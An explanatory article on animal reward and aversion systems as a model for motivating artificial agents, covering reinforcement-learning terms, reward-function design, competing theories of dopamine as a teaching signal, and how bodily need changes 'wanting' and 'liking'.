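# Animal reward and aversion systems as a model for motivation in artificial agents

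## Reward, value and drive: the basic terms

Animal reward and aversion systems are the parts of the nervous system that make some events attractive and others unpleasant, and change the animal's later behaviour to match. For example, a hungry rat returns to the arm of a maze where it found food and avoids an arm where it got a shock. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, programs similarly learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Psychologists used the term before computer scientists did, and the two fields have exchanged ideas ever since. Some researchers now want to model the motivation of artificial agents more closely on that of animals, with counterparts of hunger, pain, fading pleasure and boredom.

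To judge that proposal one needs a small vocabulary, most of it from reinforcement learning.

### A rat in a maze, a program in a grid

A rat stands at the fork of a T-shaped maze. There is a crumb of cheese two steps down the left arm and a piece twice as big five steps down the right arm. A programmer can copy the maze as a grid of squares and replace the rat with a program that moves one square at a time. The program receives 1 when it reaches the crumb and 2 when it reaches the larger piece, and after either it starts again at the fork.

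The learner, whether rat or program, is the *agent*. Its *state* is the situation it is in, here the square it occupies. (In a harder maze the state would have to include more, such as whether the cheese has already gone.) An *action* is a move the agent can make. After each action the agent enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number or signal that indicates how good or bad the present moment is. Most moves in this maze bring a reward of zero, while a shock would bring a negative reward.

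The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and the *return* is the sum it collects from some moment onward. Usually later rewards count for less than early ones. A *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The choice of γ can decide which way the agent turns. With γ at 0.9, the crumb on the second step of the left arm is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 at the fork, and the larger piece on the fifth step of the right arm is worth 0.9⁴ × 2, or about 1.31, so right is better. With γ at 0.5, the left arm is worth 0.5 and the right arm 0.125, so left is better.

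*Value* is the total future reward a learner expects from a situation or action. The maze shows how it differs from reward. The empty squares of the right arm all give a reward of zero, but an agent that knows the maze and has a γ of 0.9 puts a value of 2 on the last square before the cheese, 1.8 on the one before that, then 1.62, and so on back to 1.31 at the fork. Each value equals the reward on the next step plus γ times the value of the square where that step leads. The agent can therefore learn from each step without waiting for the end of the run. After a step, it calculates this sum and moves its old estimate for the previous square part of the way towards it. The difference between the sum and the old estimate is the reward prediction error, which has a close counterpart in the brain's dopamine cells.

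A *policy* is the agent's rule for which action to take in each state, or how likely each action is. Once the value estimates are right, a good policy is simply to go wherever the value is highest.

Suppose the rat happens to turn left on its first run and finds the crumb. Its estimate for the left arm is now higher than its estimate for the right, which is still zero. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep turning left and never learn whether the right arm holds something better. *Exploitation* means using what one has already learned. *Exploration* means trying something else in case it is better, and here each exploratory run means giving up a crumb. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022), a set of simulations of why satisfaction fades, uses one of the simplest compromises, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest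 estimate but has a small fixed probability of picking one at random. This works fairly well in a small maze but badly where rewards are rare, because random wandering hardly ever reaches one.

### What "motivation" runs together

Calling the rat "motivated" to turn right could mean several things, which turn out to be distinct when one tries to build them into an artificial agent.

The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens to the agent into reward. In the rat, it is the inherited wiring that makes cheese pleasant when the animal is hungry and makes a shock hurt. In the grid program, it is a line or two of code. Evolution or a designer sets the reward function, and the agent does not learn it from reward. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that uses reward to change estimates and behaviour, and it includes the discount factor and the rate of random exploration. The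 *values and habits* are the results of this learning, such as the rat's right turn at a particular fork. The rat was not born with that habit, and a rat from a different maze won't have it.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out that psychologists often use "reward" for an object that an animal comes back for, such as a piece of cheese. In reinforcement learning, the word means a signal, and in an animal that signal always arises inside the body. They therefore define the agent as only the part of the animal that learns and decides. A rat's stomach, its blood sugar and the circuits that compute reward all count as part of the environment. This explains how the same cheese can be worth a lot to the rat before a meal and little after one.

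An *innate drive* is a built-in tendency to find something rewarding or aversive, so drives belong to the reward function. Learned attractions can look just like innate drives. If a click always comes before the cheese, the rat will soon work to hear the click. The psychologist Clark Hull built an influential theory on this fact. He proposed that animals are born with a few primary drives (hunger, thirst, sex, avoidance of pain) and that everything else comes to motivate them through its association with those drives.

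Hull's theory had difficulty explaining curiosity. It held that a rat explores because exploring has led to food before. But hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Singh and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that curiosity is learned. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to connect exploring with food or comfort. And the chance to explore stays attractive without being paired with food, whereas a click that stops predicting cheese loses its appeal. Either fact alone might have another explanation, but together they make a good case that curiosity is in the reward function, and they illustrate how to test whether a motive is built in or learned.

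The effect of the reward function is easiest to see in a board game. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, starts with only the rules of a game and learns by playing against itself. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes compares two versions of such a program playing Reversi. One gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the other gets the reverse. With the same learning algorithm and the same amount of practice, the first gets better and better at winning, while the second gets better and better at losing, until it is superhuman at "Anti-Reversi", a game in which each side tries to make the other win. Every value the program learns changes too, so a corner that was worth taking in the first version is worth avoiding in the second.

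Smaller gaps in a reward function also affect play. AlphaZero's usual reward distinguishes only between wins, losses and, in chess, draws. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes how the program often makes moves that look plainly poor to a human once victory is certain, because a narrow win earns the same reward as a crushing one.

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and spend the rest on how to maximise it, and sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to model artificial motivation on animals, because drives are the part that gets little attention.

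### Objective and subjective reward

A reward function is usually a means to some other end. Dubey and colleagues distinguish *objective reward*, which measures what the designer or evolution wants achieved, from *subjective reward*, which the agent actually receives and learns from. They add that evolution "desires" things only in a much more complicated sense than a designer does. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, which makes leaving offspring the objective.

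A rat could not learn much if offspring were its only reward signal, because the signal would come weeks or months after the meals and escapes that made it possible, and a rat that made one bad mistake early would never receive it. So the rat learns from sweetness and pain instead, which come within moments of the act. The agent's time horizon can also differ from that of the objective. In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, the objective is the undiscounted sum of reward over a fixed lifetime, but the agent does not know how long it will live, so it maximises a discounted sum.

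The grid program's reward is subjective in this sense because somebody chose the numbers it learns from. The term "subjective" here implies nothing about feelings.

The two kinds of reward can differ, as when animals eagerly eat food that meets no bodily need, but the difference can also help an agent. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that had to find and open boxes to get food, and scored them only on how much they ate. The best reward function they found favoured opening boxes as well as eating, and agents that learned from it ate more over their lives than agents whose reward depended only on eating.

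The designer of an artificial agent has to do this work by hand or find a way to automate it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated walking robot for which researchers add up a reward for staying upright, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort. They hope that any behaviour that scores well on that sum will look like walking.

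Adding everything into one number is open to dispute. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) accepts that evolution optimises a single thing, reproductive fitness, but argues that the resulting animal must balance several objectives that do not reduce to one. A single number causes no problem when a rat is choosing between two pieces of cheese, but it is much less clear that one number is the right description when the rat is thirsty, frightened and hungry at once.

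### Where these things are in the brain

Five brain regions come up repeatedly in research on reward and aversion.

- The ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, contains many of the cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger central to learning from reward.
- The striatum, deep in the forebrain, receives much of that dopamine and helps to select actions and form habits. It is the main way into a larger group of structures, the basal ganglia.
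- The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors bodily conditions such as energy, water and temperature, and helps to produce hunger and thirst.
- The lateral habenula, a tiny region near the middle of the brain, becomes more active when something bad happens or an expected reward fails to come, and it quiets dopamine cells.
- The cortex, the folded outer layer, supports perception, prediction and planning.

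Byrnes maps the computational terms onto this anatomy, assigning learning to the cortex and basal ganglia and the reward function mainly to the hypothalamus and brainstem. This is a useful first sketch, but the ventral tegmental area fits it awkwardly because it lies in the brainstem and yet sends out what looks like a learning signal. Not all neuroscientists accept that the brain does reinforcement learning. Byrnes calls the idea controversial and thinks much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define the term. The brain does not run the particular algorithms that computer scientists publish as reinforcement learning, but the term can also mean that actions with good consequences become more frequent, which psychologists have known for over a century.

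### How developers train a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, get most of their training without any reward. In pre-training, the model processes a vast body of text, predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the correct token more probable. For Claude Opus 5, this text came to more than ten trillion tokens, according to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026). The resulting model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, so developers train it further in the same way on examples of instructions with good answers. Reinforcement learning comes after that. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come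 from a reward model, a separate network that has learned from people's rankings to predict which answer they would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. In the terms of the maze, the language model is the agent, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action.

The rule that agents do not learn their reward function holds even when that function is a trained network, as a language model's reward model is. The reward model learns from people's rankings, not from the rewards the language model receives. For the language model, it is as fixed as the taste of cheese is for the rat, at least until the developers replace it.

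The swapped signs of the Reversi example have also occurred by accident. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a model on human ratings. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, and together the two reversals kept the text fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

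Anyone who wants to copy a feature of animal motivation needs to know whether it is part of the animal's reward function, part of its learning algorithm, or a result of learning. If the urgency of pain is in the reward function, a designer has to write something like it into the agent's reward function. If boredom comes from the way animals explore, the designer would change the learning algorithm instead. If an apparent drive is a habit that any good learner would pick up in the same surroundings, the designer may not need to build it at all. The same question applies to dopamine, hunger and fading pleasure.

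## Dopamine as a teaching signal

Many dopamine cells fire in a pattern that closely follows the formula for the error in temporal-difference learning, the computer science method the agent in the maze used to correct its estimate for each square from the square after it. This match has shaped research on learning since the 1990s and is the main reason to think that animals and programs learn from reward in a similar way. Several laboratories now dispute the match.

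### The temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference error, written δ, is the reward prediction error from the maze put into symbols. It is the reward r plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one:

δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

A positive error means that the old state was better than the agent thought, and a negative error means that it was worse. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error by which the agent corrects its old estimate:

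V(old) ← V(old) + αδ

Suppose a thirsty monkey sits in a chair. A light comes on at an unpredictable moment, and a drop of juice arrives shortly afterwards. The juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The light starts with a value of zero. Because the monkey can't predict when the light will come on, the example also keeps the value of waiting at zero throughout, a simplification that matters later.

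Each trial then has two errors. When the light comes on, no juice has arrived yet, so the error is the value of the light minus zero. When the juice arrives, no more reward is expected, so the error is 1 minus the value of the light.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
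| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Over the first three trials, the prediction error moves from the juice to the light. The juice stays equally good, but the monkey is less surprised by it each time. On the fourth trial, the light raises the monkey's expectation to 0.875 but no juice arrives, so the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

If the gap between light and juice consists of many short steps, the error moves back through them over repeated trials. The first drop of juice raises the value of the last step only. On the next trial, entering that step is better than expected, which raises the value of the step before it, and this repeats until the error reaches the light. The learner can therefore bridge a long delay although each update compares only two neighbouring moments. An older rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, also bases learning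 on the difference between expected and actual reward. But it treats the whole trial as a single event, so it cannot produce a burst at the light or a dip at the exact moment when the juice fails to come.

### Recordings from monkeys

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared this formula with the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys. The monkeys were learning that a flash of light came before a bit of apple or juice, according to The Transmitter's article *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*. The cells showed the three features in the table. At first they did not respond to the light but fired in a burst at the juice. After training they fired in a burst at the light and responded much less to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dipped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

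The fit was impressive because computer scientists had developed the formula for programs, not to describe dopamine cells. By 1992, a program trained with it could play backgammon well.

A follow-up showed that the monkeys' predictions depended on more than the time since the cue. In 1998 Hollerman and Schultz sometimes gave trained monkeys the reward half a second early. The cells responded strongly, as expected for a surprise, but they did not dip at the usual reward time. A learner that only timed the interval since the cue would still have expected a reward then. The monkeys seem to have treated the trial as finished. What a learner predicts depends on which states it distinguishes, and much of the later dispute is about what those states are.

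Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues tested this with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. They activated dopamine cells just as an expected reward arrived, and the animals later responded more to the cue that preceded the reward, as expected if the extra dopamine acts as a positive prediction error.

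On this account, a burst of dopamine conveys new information about reward rather than measuring pleasure. Wanting something and liking it can occur separately.

### A circuit that subtracts the recent past

To calculate the error, a brain circuit has to compare the value of the present moment with the value a moment earlier. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that does this in mice. It is in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, and they found that D1 neurons, one of the two main cell types there, drive the calculation.

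A drop of water sets off learning all over the brain, so the researchers replaced it with a laser that activated dopamine fibres in the accumbens, at a strength that matched the response to a real drop of water. Mice smelled one of two odours, and a laser pulse followed one of them on 75% of trials. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at that odour and dip when the pulse was omitted, and it rose less when the pulse was expected. The odour response and the dip were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons responded more and more to the odour and stayed active through the trial, much as a value estimate should. D2 neurons, the other main type, showed no such change.

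In the next experiment, the researchers directly stimulated the D1 neurons of untrained mice in seven different patterns and observed the dopamine cells. Dopamine activity first rose in a burst that peaked within a tenth of a second, and a delayed inhibition followed. One might not expect the initial rise, because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, and some of them connect to dopamine cells.

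A burst followed by inhibition amounts to a subtraction. At any moment the burst reflects what the D1 neurons are doing now, and the inhibition reflects what they were doing slightly earlier. Say the D1 neurons go from 0 to 10 when an odour comes on, hold at 10 for a while and then return to 0. Let the dopamine cell count the current input at 0.9 of its strength and subtract the earlier input in full:

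- When the odour comes on: 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- While the D1 activity holds steady: 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1
- When it stops: 0 − 10 = −10

This is γV(new) − V(old) with γ at 0.9, and it gives the burst at the cue. When the D1 activity stops, the formula gives −10, which cancels most of the response to a reward arriving at that moment and appears as a dip if no reward arrives. Real dopamine cells showed all of this, including the faint suppression between the cue and the end of the D1 activity, which deepened when the researchers stimulated the D1 neurons faster. The suppression is good evidence for the discounted formula in particular, because a circuit that responded only to changes in its input would return to its ordinary rate during that period.

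In this circuit, the discount factor, γ, depends on the balance between the burst and the inhibition. Campbell and colleagues estimated it at 0.53 per second, close to an earlier estimate of 0.56 from mice in a different task, although another group had estimated about 0.9. Each dopamine cell could have its own balance and therefore its own γ. A mixture of cells with low and high γ would discount steeply over the first moments and more gently after that, as animals and people usually do, unlike a learner with a single γ.

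The researchers also tested the circuit with real water. They used a drug to silence the accumbens in mice that had learned that an odour predicted water. The mice still drank, but their dopamine cells responded less to the odour and far more to the water it predicted, as if that water were a surprise again. Their response to unpredicted water stayed the same.

Some of the mechanism is still unclear. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the D1 neurons produce the burst by silencing other inhibitory cells that normally restrain the dopamine cells, and that a slower pathway produces the inhibition. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist outside the project, says the case would be stronger if stimulating the circuit changed what mice choose. So far the researchers have seen only changes in facial movement after odour training.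 But the subtraction works in untrained mice, so the resemblance to temporal-difference learning is hard to dismiss as something experimenters read into the recordings.

### Learning backwards from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the resemblance has misled the field. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, he gives the example of someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant. They can learn to avoid it by searching their memory for a cause, without having continually predicted sickness during the meal.

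Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor", for adjusted net contingency for causal relations). When a reward arrives, the animal checks whether a particular cue came before it more often than chance would allow. It then converts this backward-looking association into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

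P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose an animal hears a tone 100 times and gets ten rewards, each preceded by the tone. The backward association, which is the share of rewards preceded by the tone, is 100%, but the chance that a tone will be followed by a reward is only 1 × 10/100, or 10%. On this theory, dopamine marks an event as important enough to trace to its cause. In most standard experiments that signal looks just like a prediction error, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the two should differ.

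The simplest experiment used mice that had never been in an experiment before. They received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew over successive drops in every animal. If dopamine is a prediction error, the response should have been largest for the first drops, then shrunk a little as the mice learned to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably weren't just slowly learning that sugar is good. The response was also larger after a long gap than after a short one, whereas a prediction error should be larger when a drop comes sooner than expected.

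In another test, mice learned that a tone came three seconds before sugar, and the researchers then permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice adjusted the timing of their licks, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. Discounting should have reduced it. With a discount factor of 0.53 per second, the figure from Uchida's laboratory, six more seconds of waiting would cut the sugar's value to about a fiftieth. Even a factor of 0.9 would cut it to about half.

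A third experiment tested how prediction errors move back in time from a reward to earlier cues. One cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine cells from the second cue until the sugar arrived. This should have kept any positive error from reaching the first cue. Yet every mouse learned the task, and its dopamine cells came to respond to the first cue.

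Jeong and colleagues found that dopamine matched the predictions of ANCCR, rather than those of the prediction-error account, in all eleven tests. They admit, though, that they could rule out only the versions of temporal-difference learning that make the usual assumptions about states.

Joe Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had repeated the tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, though it had not yet published the work. Uchida adds, in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, that ANCCR has trouble with findings that temporal-difference learning explains easily. For example, when no reward follows a cue, dopamine dips further if the cue signals a 90% chance of reward than if it signals a 10% chance, and ANCCR needs extra assumptions to produce this difference. Uchida's laboratory had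 also teleported mice in virtual reality as they approached a reward. Dopamine rose briefly when a mouse jumped nearer to the reward and fell briefly when it jumped farther away, as expected if dopamine tracks changes in value. When the group simulated this experiment with ANCCR, the pattern did not appear.

Namboodiri responds that temporal-difference learning is a family of models, and that no single one fits all the data. Researchers choose which states the animal is assumed to distinguish, and with enough freedom in that choice they could fit nearly any result. The objection is fair, but it is weaker when a particular choice of states correctly predicts the result of a new experiment.

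### The value of waiting

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), also from Uchida's laboratory, reports such an experiment. It concerned the assumption in the light-and-juice example that waiting has no value.

Thirty mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time. Some then also received water without warning on trials that had previously been blank. Odour A was as reliable as before, but these mice licked less when they smelled it, and their dopamine response to it fell. Another group received the same number of extra drops, each after a new odour, C. Their licking did not fall, and their dopamine response to odour A fell much less. The first result is well known and, on its own, fits a backward-looking theory such as ANCCR, because many rewards now arrived without odour A before them. But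 the same was true for the second group, so ANCCR predicts nearly the same drop in both.

The temporal-difference explanation depends on the value of waiting just before the odour. Waiting becomes valuable when free water can arrive at any time. If odour A is worth 0.75, the error at the odour falls from 0.75 when waiting is worth nothing to 0.35 when waiting is worth 0.4. When odour C comes before the extra water, a waiting mouse is always at least an odour and a delay away from its next drop, so discounting keeps the value of waiting lower than when the water is unsignalled.

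To match the data in detail, Qian and colleagues gave their model two waiting states, one for early in the gap between trials and one for late, when the next trial could start at any moment. Mice that had been getting free water stopped licking after an odour that meant no reward, then gradually started again as the next trial drew near. The model also predicted this behaviour, which it was not built to explain.

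The researchers had designed those two states by hand, which is what Namboodiri objects to. So they also trained small neural networks that received only the odours and rewards and learned from temporal-difference errors. The networks developed similar states by themselves and reproduced the results. By contrast, Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none gave the right pattern.

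ANCCR might still be compatible with the experiment if mice partly confuse odours A and C, which produced nearly identical activity in the trained networks. A reward after C would then weaken the association with A less. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole difference, so for now the experiment is strong evidence against ANCCR as first published.

### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

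Namboodiri's group has since found an effect that the usual temporal-difference models did not predict. For *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before sugar water. One group of mice waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while the other waited about 600 seconds and had six.

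The first group needed 94 trials on average before it began to lick at the tone, and the second needed 8.8, which is roughly an hour and a half of training in both cases. In effect, nine out of ten of the first group's more closely spaced trials added nothing to learning. A dopamine response to the tone emerged after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second, the same ratio. Two further groups, with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, took 176 and 16.7 trials to learn. In a version with electric shocks, mice whose shocks were three times as far apart learned in a third as many trials.

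The rule has a limit. With an hour between trials it predicts learning after 1.3 trials, and the mice took 3.6.

Burke and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the faster learning. Mice that got only six trials a day, but 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly as those that got 50, so having fewer trials a day was not the cause. Keeping the six-trial mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made no difference either. Free chocolate milk during the long gaps barely slowed learning about the sugar water. Learning speed apparently depends mostly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

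ANCCR implies this rule. It updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, but it tracks the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. Bayes' rule works properly only if the association and the rates cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each one has to change the association ten times as much.

In temporal-difference learning, the modeller picks the learning rate, and nothing in the formula ties it to the spacing of rewards. When Burke and colleagues added by hand a rule linking the two, the model fit the mice's behaviour almost as well as ANCCR did, but it still needed more total training time when trials were far apart and got the final size of the dopamine response wrong. The finding therefore exposes a large gap in the standard theory but does not rule out that dopamine carries a prediction error.

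A further experiment, on extinction, is harder to reconcile with the standard theory. Extinction is the loss of a learned response when the cue stops leading to reward. Animals usually recover the response within a few trials once the reward returns, so the memory must have survived. Researchers who use prediction-error models often explain this by assuming that the animal associates the old learning and the new learning with different hidden contexts.

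Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. Some mice then heard only A, without sugar, for five daily sessions and stopped responding to it. In later sessions they heard only B, still with sugar on half the trials. If the hidden-context explanation is right, the memory of A was still stored by then, and rewards after B should not affect it. ANCCR implies that these rewards should weaken it, because every reward that arrives without A weakens the backward association between the two. When the researchers restored the original rule, the mice were much slower to respond to A again than to B.

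In a related version, with the two kinds of trial mixed together, suppressing dopamine cells at the moment of B's reward kept the memory of A intact. Dopamine therefore has a causal role in the backward-looking process. Temporal-difference learning also looks back to some extent, because an error at the reward corrects the values of the states that came before it, but it does not correct a cue that was absent from the trial. The brain could plausibly calculate prediction errors in the way Campbell and colleagues describe and also update some memories only when a reward arrives. Namboodiri says the circuit finding does not rule out his model.

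### Error or learning rate

The standard theory identifies dopamine with δ in the update rule V ← V + αδ. Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman propose that it is closer to α, and sets how much the animal changes after an experience. They also think the animal adjusts its behaviour, or policy, directly and does not need to learn the value of each state first, an approach that machine learning also uses.

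Their evidence comes from mice they followed from the first day of training, whereas most earlier work had used animals that already knew the task. Coddington told The Transmitter that dopamine cells still respond strongly to a reward that a trained mouse fully expects. In the table, by contrast, the error at the juice shrinks towards zero. A learning rate should also fall as the animal improves, since large corrections to a nearly perfect skill overshoot, but it need not reach zero. The continued strong response is hard for the simplest prediction-error model to explain. It is easier to explain with models in which the animal is unsure exactly when the reward will come, because the reward is then always slightly surprising.

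More recent work from Janelia points in a similar direction. *Large Rewards Accelerate Learning Speed by Extending Brain Signals* (Neuroscience News) reports that bigger rewards produce larger and longer dopamine signals and help animals learn faster. This result alone does not decide between the theories. In the light-and-juice example, a drop worth 4 would raise the value of the light to 2 after one trial, so a monkey that starts licking once the value passes 1 would learn faster with no change in α. Separating the two theories requires measuring what fraction of the remaining distance to its final level the animal covers on each trial. Under the standard rule with a fixed α, that fraction is the same for any reward size.

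### Cells that respond to different things

All of these theories treat dopamine as one signal. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues published recordings from single dopamine cells in mice navigating a virtual maze. Some cells responded to things the mouse saw, some to its movements, and others to more abstract features of the task. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist who worked on the data, had expected the usual formula to explain them, but it did not. Other laboratories have found dopamine cells that respond to threats but not rewards, and dopamine signals that track errors in predicting the animal's own actions. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) found in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* that even a neutral cue triggers dopamine release in mice while it is new, and that the response fades with repetition.

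In 2024, Lee, Witten, Daw and colleagues proposed a way to keep the reward prediction error formula. No dopamine cell receives input from the whole brain, so in their model each cell calculates an error from only the inputs it receives. A cell therefore responds to whatever its inputs mostly concern, such as position or movement, and together the cells still produce the full error. This is a plausible reading of the anatomy, but Dudman objects that the model reproduces the general pattern of the recordings and not the actual numbers.

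Differences between cells could also be useful in themselves. Machine-learning programs improved on many tasks when researchers had them learn the whole spread of possible rewards and not only the average, as Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. A group of simple learners can learn this spread if some are optimistic, adjusting more after positive errors, and others are pessimistic, adjusting more after negative ones. If a cue brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, a learner that adjusts its estimate by 0.3 of every positive error and 0.1 of every negative one will settle near 0.75. A learner with these rates reversed will settle near 0.25. After a cue that always brings 0.5, both settle at 0.5, so the group can distinguish a gamble from a sure reward with the same average. Lowet and colleagues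 attribute this kind of learning to a circuit in the striatum whose two sides oppose each other.

Perhaps the most careful defence of the standard theory is *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024). Gershman and colleagues accept that the theory's original form is probably too simple, and argue that a more general kind of prediction error can explain why dopamine responds to sights and movements and why it influences the choice of action. They say it can also explain ramps, the steady rise in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward. The simple theory has trouble explaining ramps because an animal should learn to expect a rise that happens every time, and the error should then disappear. One suggestion is that the animal is never quite sure how far it has to go, so each step produces a small positive error. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps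 reflect environmental timescales* found that ramps appeared only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves, which any explanation has to account for. Gershman and colleagues also concede that several other findings seem to need a different kind of theory.

### Where the reward comes from

None of this settles what r should be. In Campbell's first experiment, a laser pulse replaced the water reward for following the odour, and the circuit learned to predict the pulse. ANCCR has a similar gap because it starts with events that already matter to the animal and identifies their causes. Daw told Mesa that nobody yet knows how the brain sets the value of a reward in the first place.

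What dopamine cells respond to depends on the situation. Jesse Goldberg's group at Cornell found that when a songbird practises its song, its dopamine cells respond to errors in its singing, with no food or drink involved. When a female answers a male's song, his dopamine cells stop responding to water and to his own performance and respond to her call instead.

Temporal-difference learning is already standard in artificial agents, but designers can draw on dopamine research in many other ways to improve how agents use reward. For example, an agent can use several discount factors at once, track the spread of rewards, or learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. The dopamine system is mostly a guide to how an animal uses reward, and studying it does not settle whether water, a well-sung note or a laser pulse should count as a reward.

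## How bodily need changes what is wanted

A thirsty animal can value a drop of water highly, then not at all once it has drunk. Food tastes better to a hungry person, warmth feels better in the cold, and even seawater becomes pleasant to an animal that is short of salt. Psychologists call this change in pleasure alliesthesia. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates suggested that bodily need acts on learned cues as well as on the rewards themselves, as Kent Berridge recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). The smell of a bakery would then attract a hungry passer-by more than a full one, even if both had learned the same things about bakeries.

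### Wanting and liking

Berridge, a neuroscientist, separates two parts of reward that usually occur together. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting a reward. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue, which catches an animal's attention, draws the animal closer and makes it willing to work for the reward. Berridge uses quotation marks because a rat might show either without consciously feeling anything.

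To measure liking, researchers squirt a liquid into a rat's mouth and film its face. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, while a rat that tastes something nasty gapes and shakes its head. To measure wanting, they record how readily the rat approaches something or how hard it works to get it.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin to remove up to 99% of the dopamine from the striatum of rats. Such rats stop eating and will starve unless someone feeds them. But they still made the usual movements of pleasure when sugar touched their tongues, and they gaped at bitter quinine just as healthy rats do. Two years later, Wyvell and Berridge raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens. A cue for sugar then set off much more lever pressing, but the rats' faces showed no extra pleasure at the sugar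 itself. The two experiments are strong evidence that dopamine drives wanting and that liking depends on something else.

Berridge and Robinson also concluded that animals don't need dopamine to learn about rewards, which is harder to accept. In their main test, the depleted rats learned to dislike a taste that had come before illness. That is only one kind of learning, and the laser experiments on dopamine cells show that extra dopamine can strengthen learning about a cue. A burst of dopamine could well both teach the animal about a cue and make the cue attractive at that moment.

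### The salt experiment

If wanting depends on the body's present state, a sudden new need should make a cue attractive even if the animal has only bad memories of it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with twelve rats. (This is Mike Robinson. The co-author of the 1998 paper is Terry Robinson.)

From time to time a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A different lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

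The researchers then injected two drugs that produce the hormonal signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not just made them more active or keener on levers in general. Most of the rats also made the facial movements that signal liking while the salt lever was out, though they had never tasted salt in this state.

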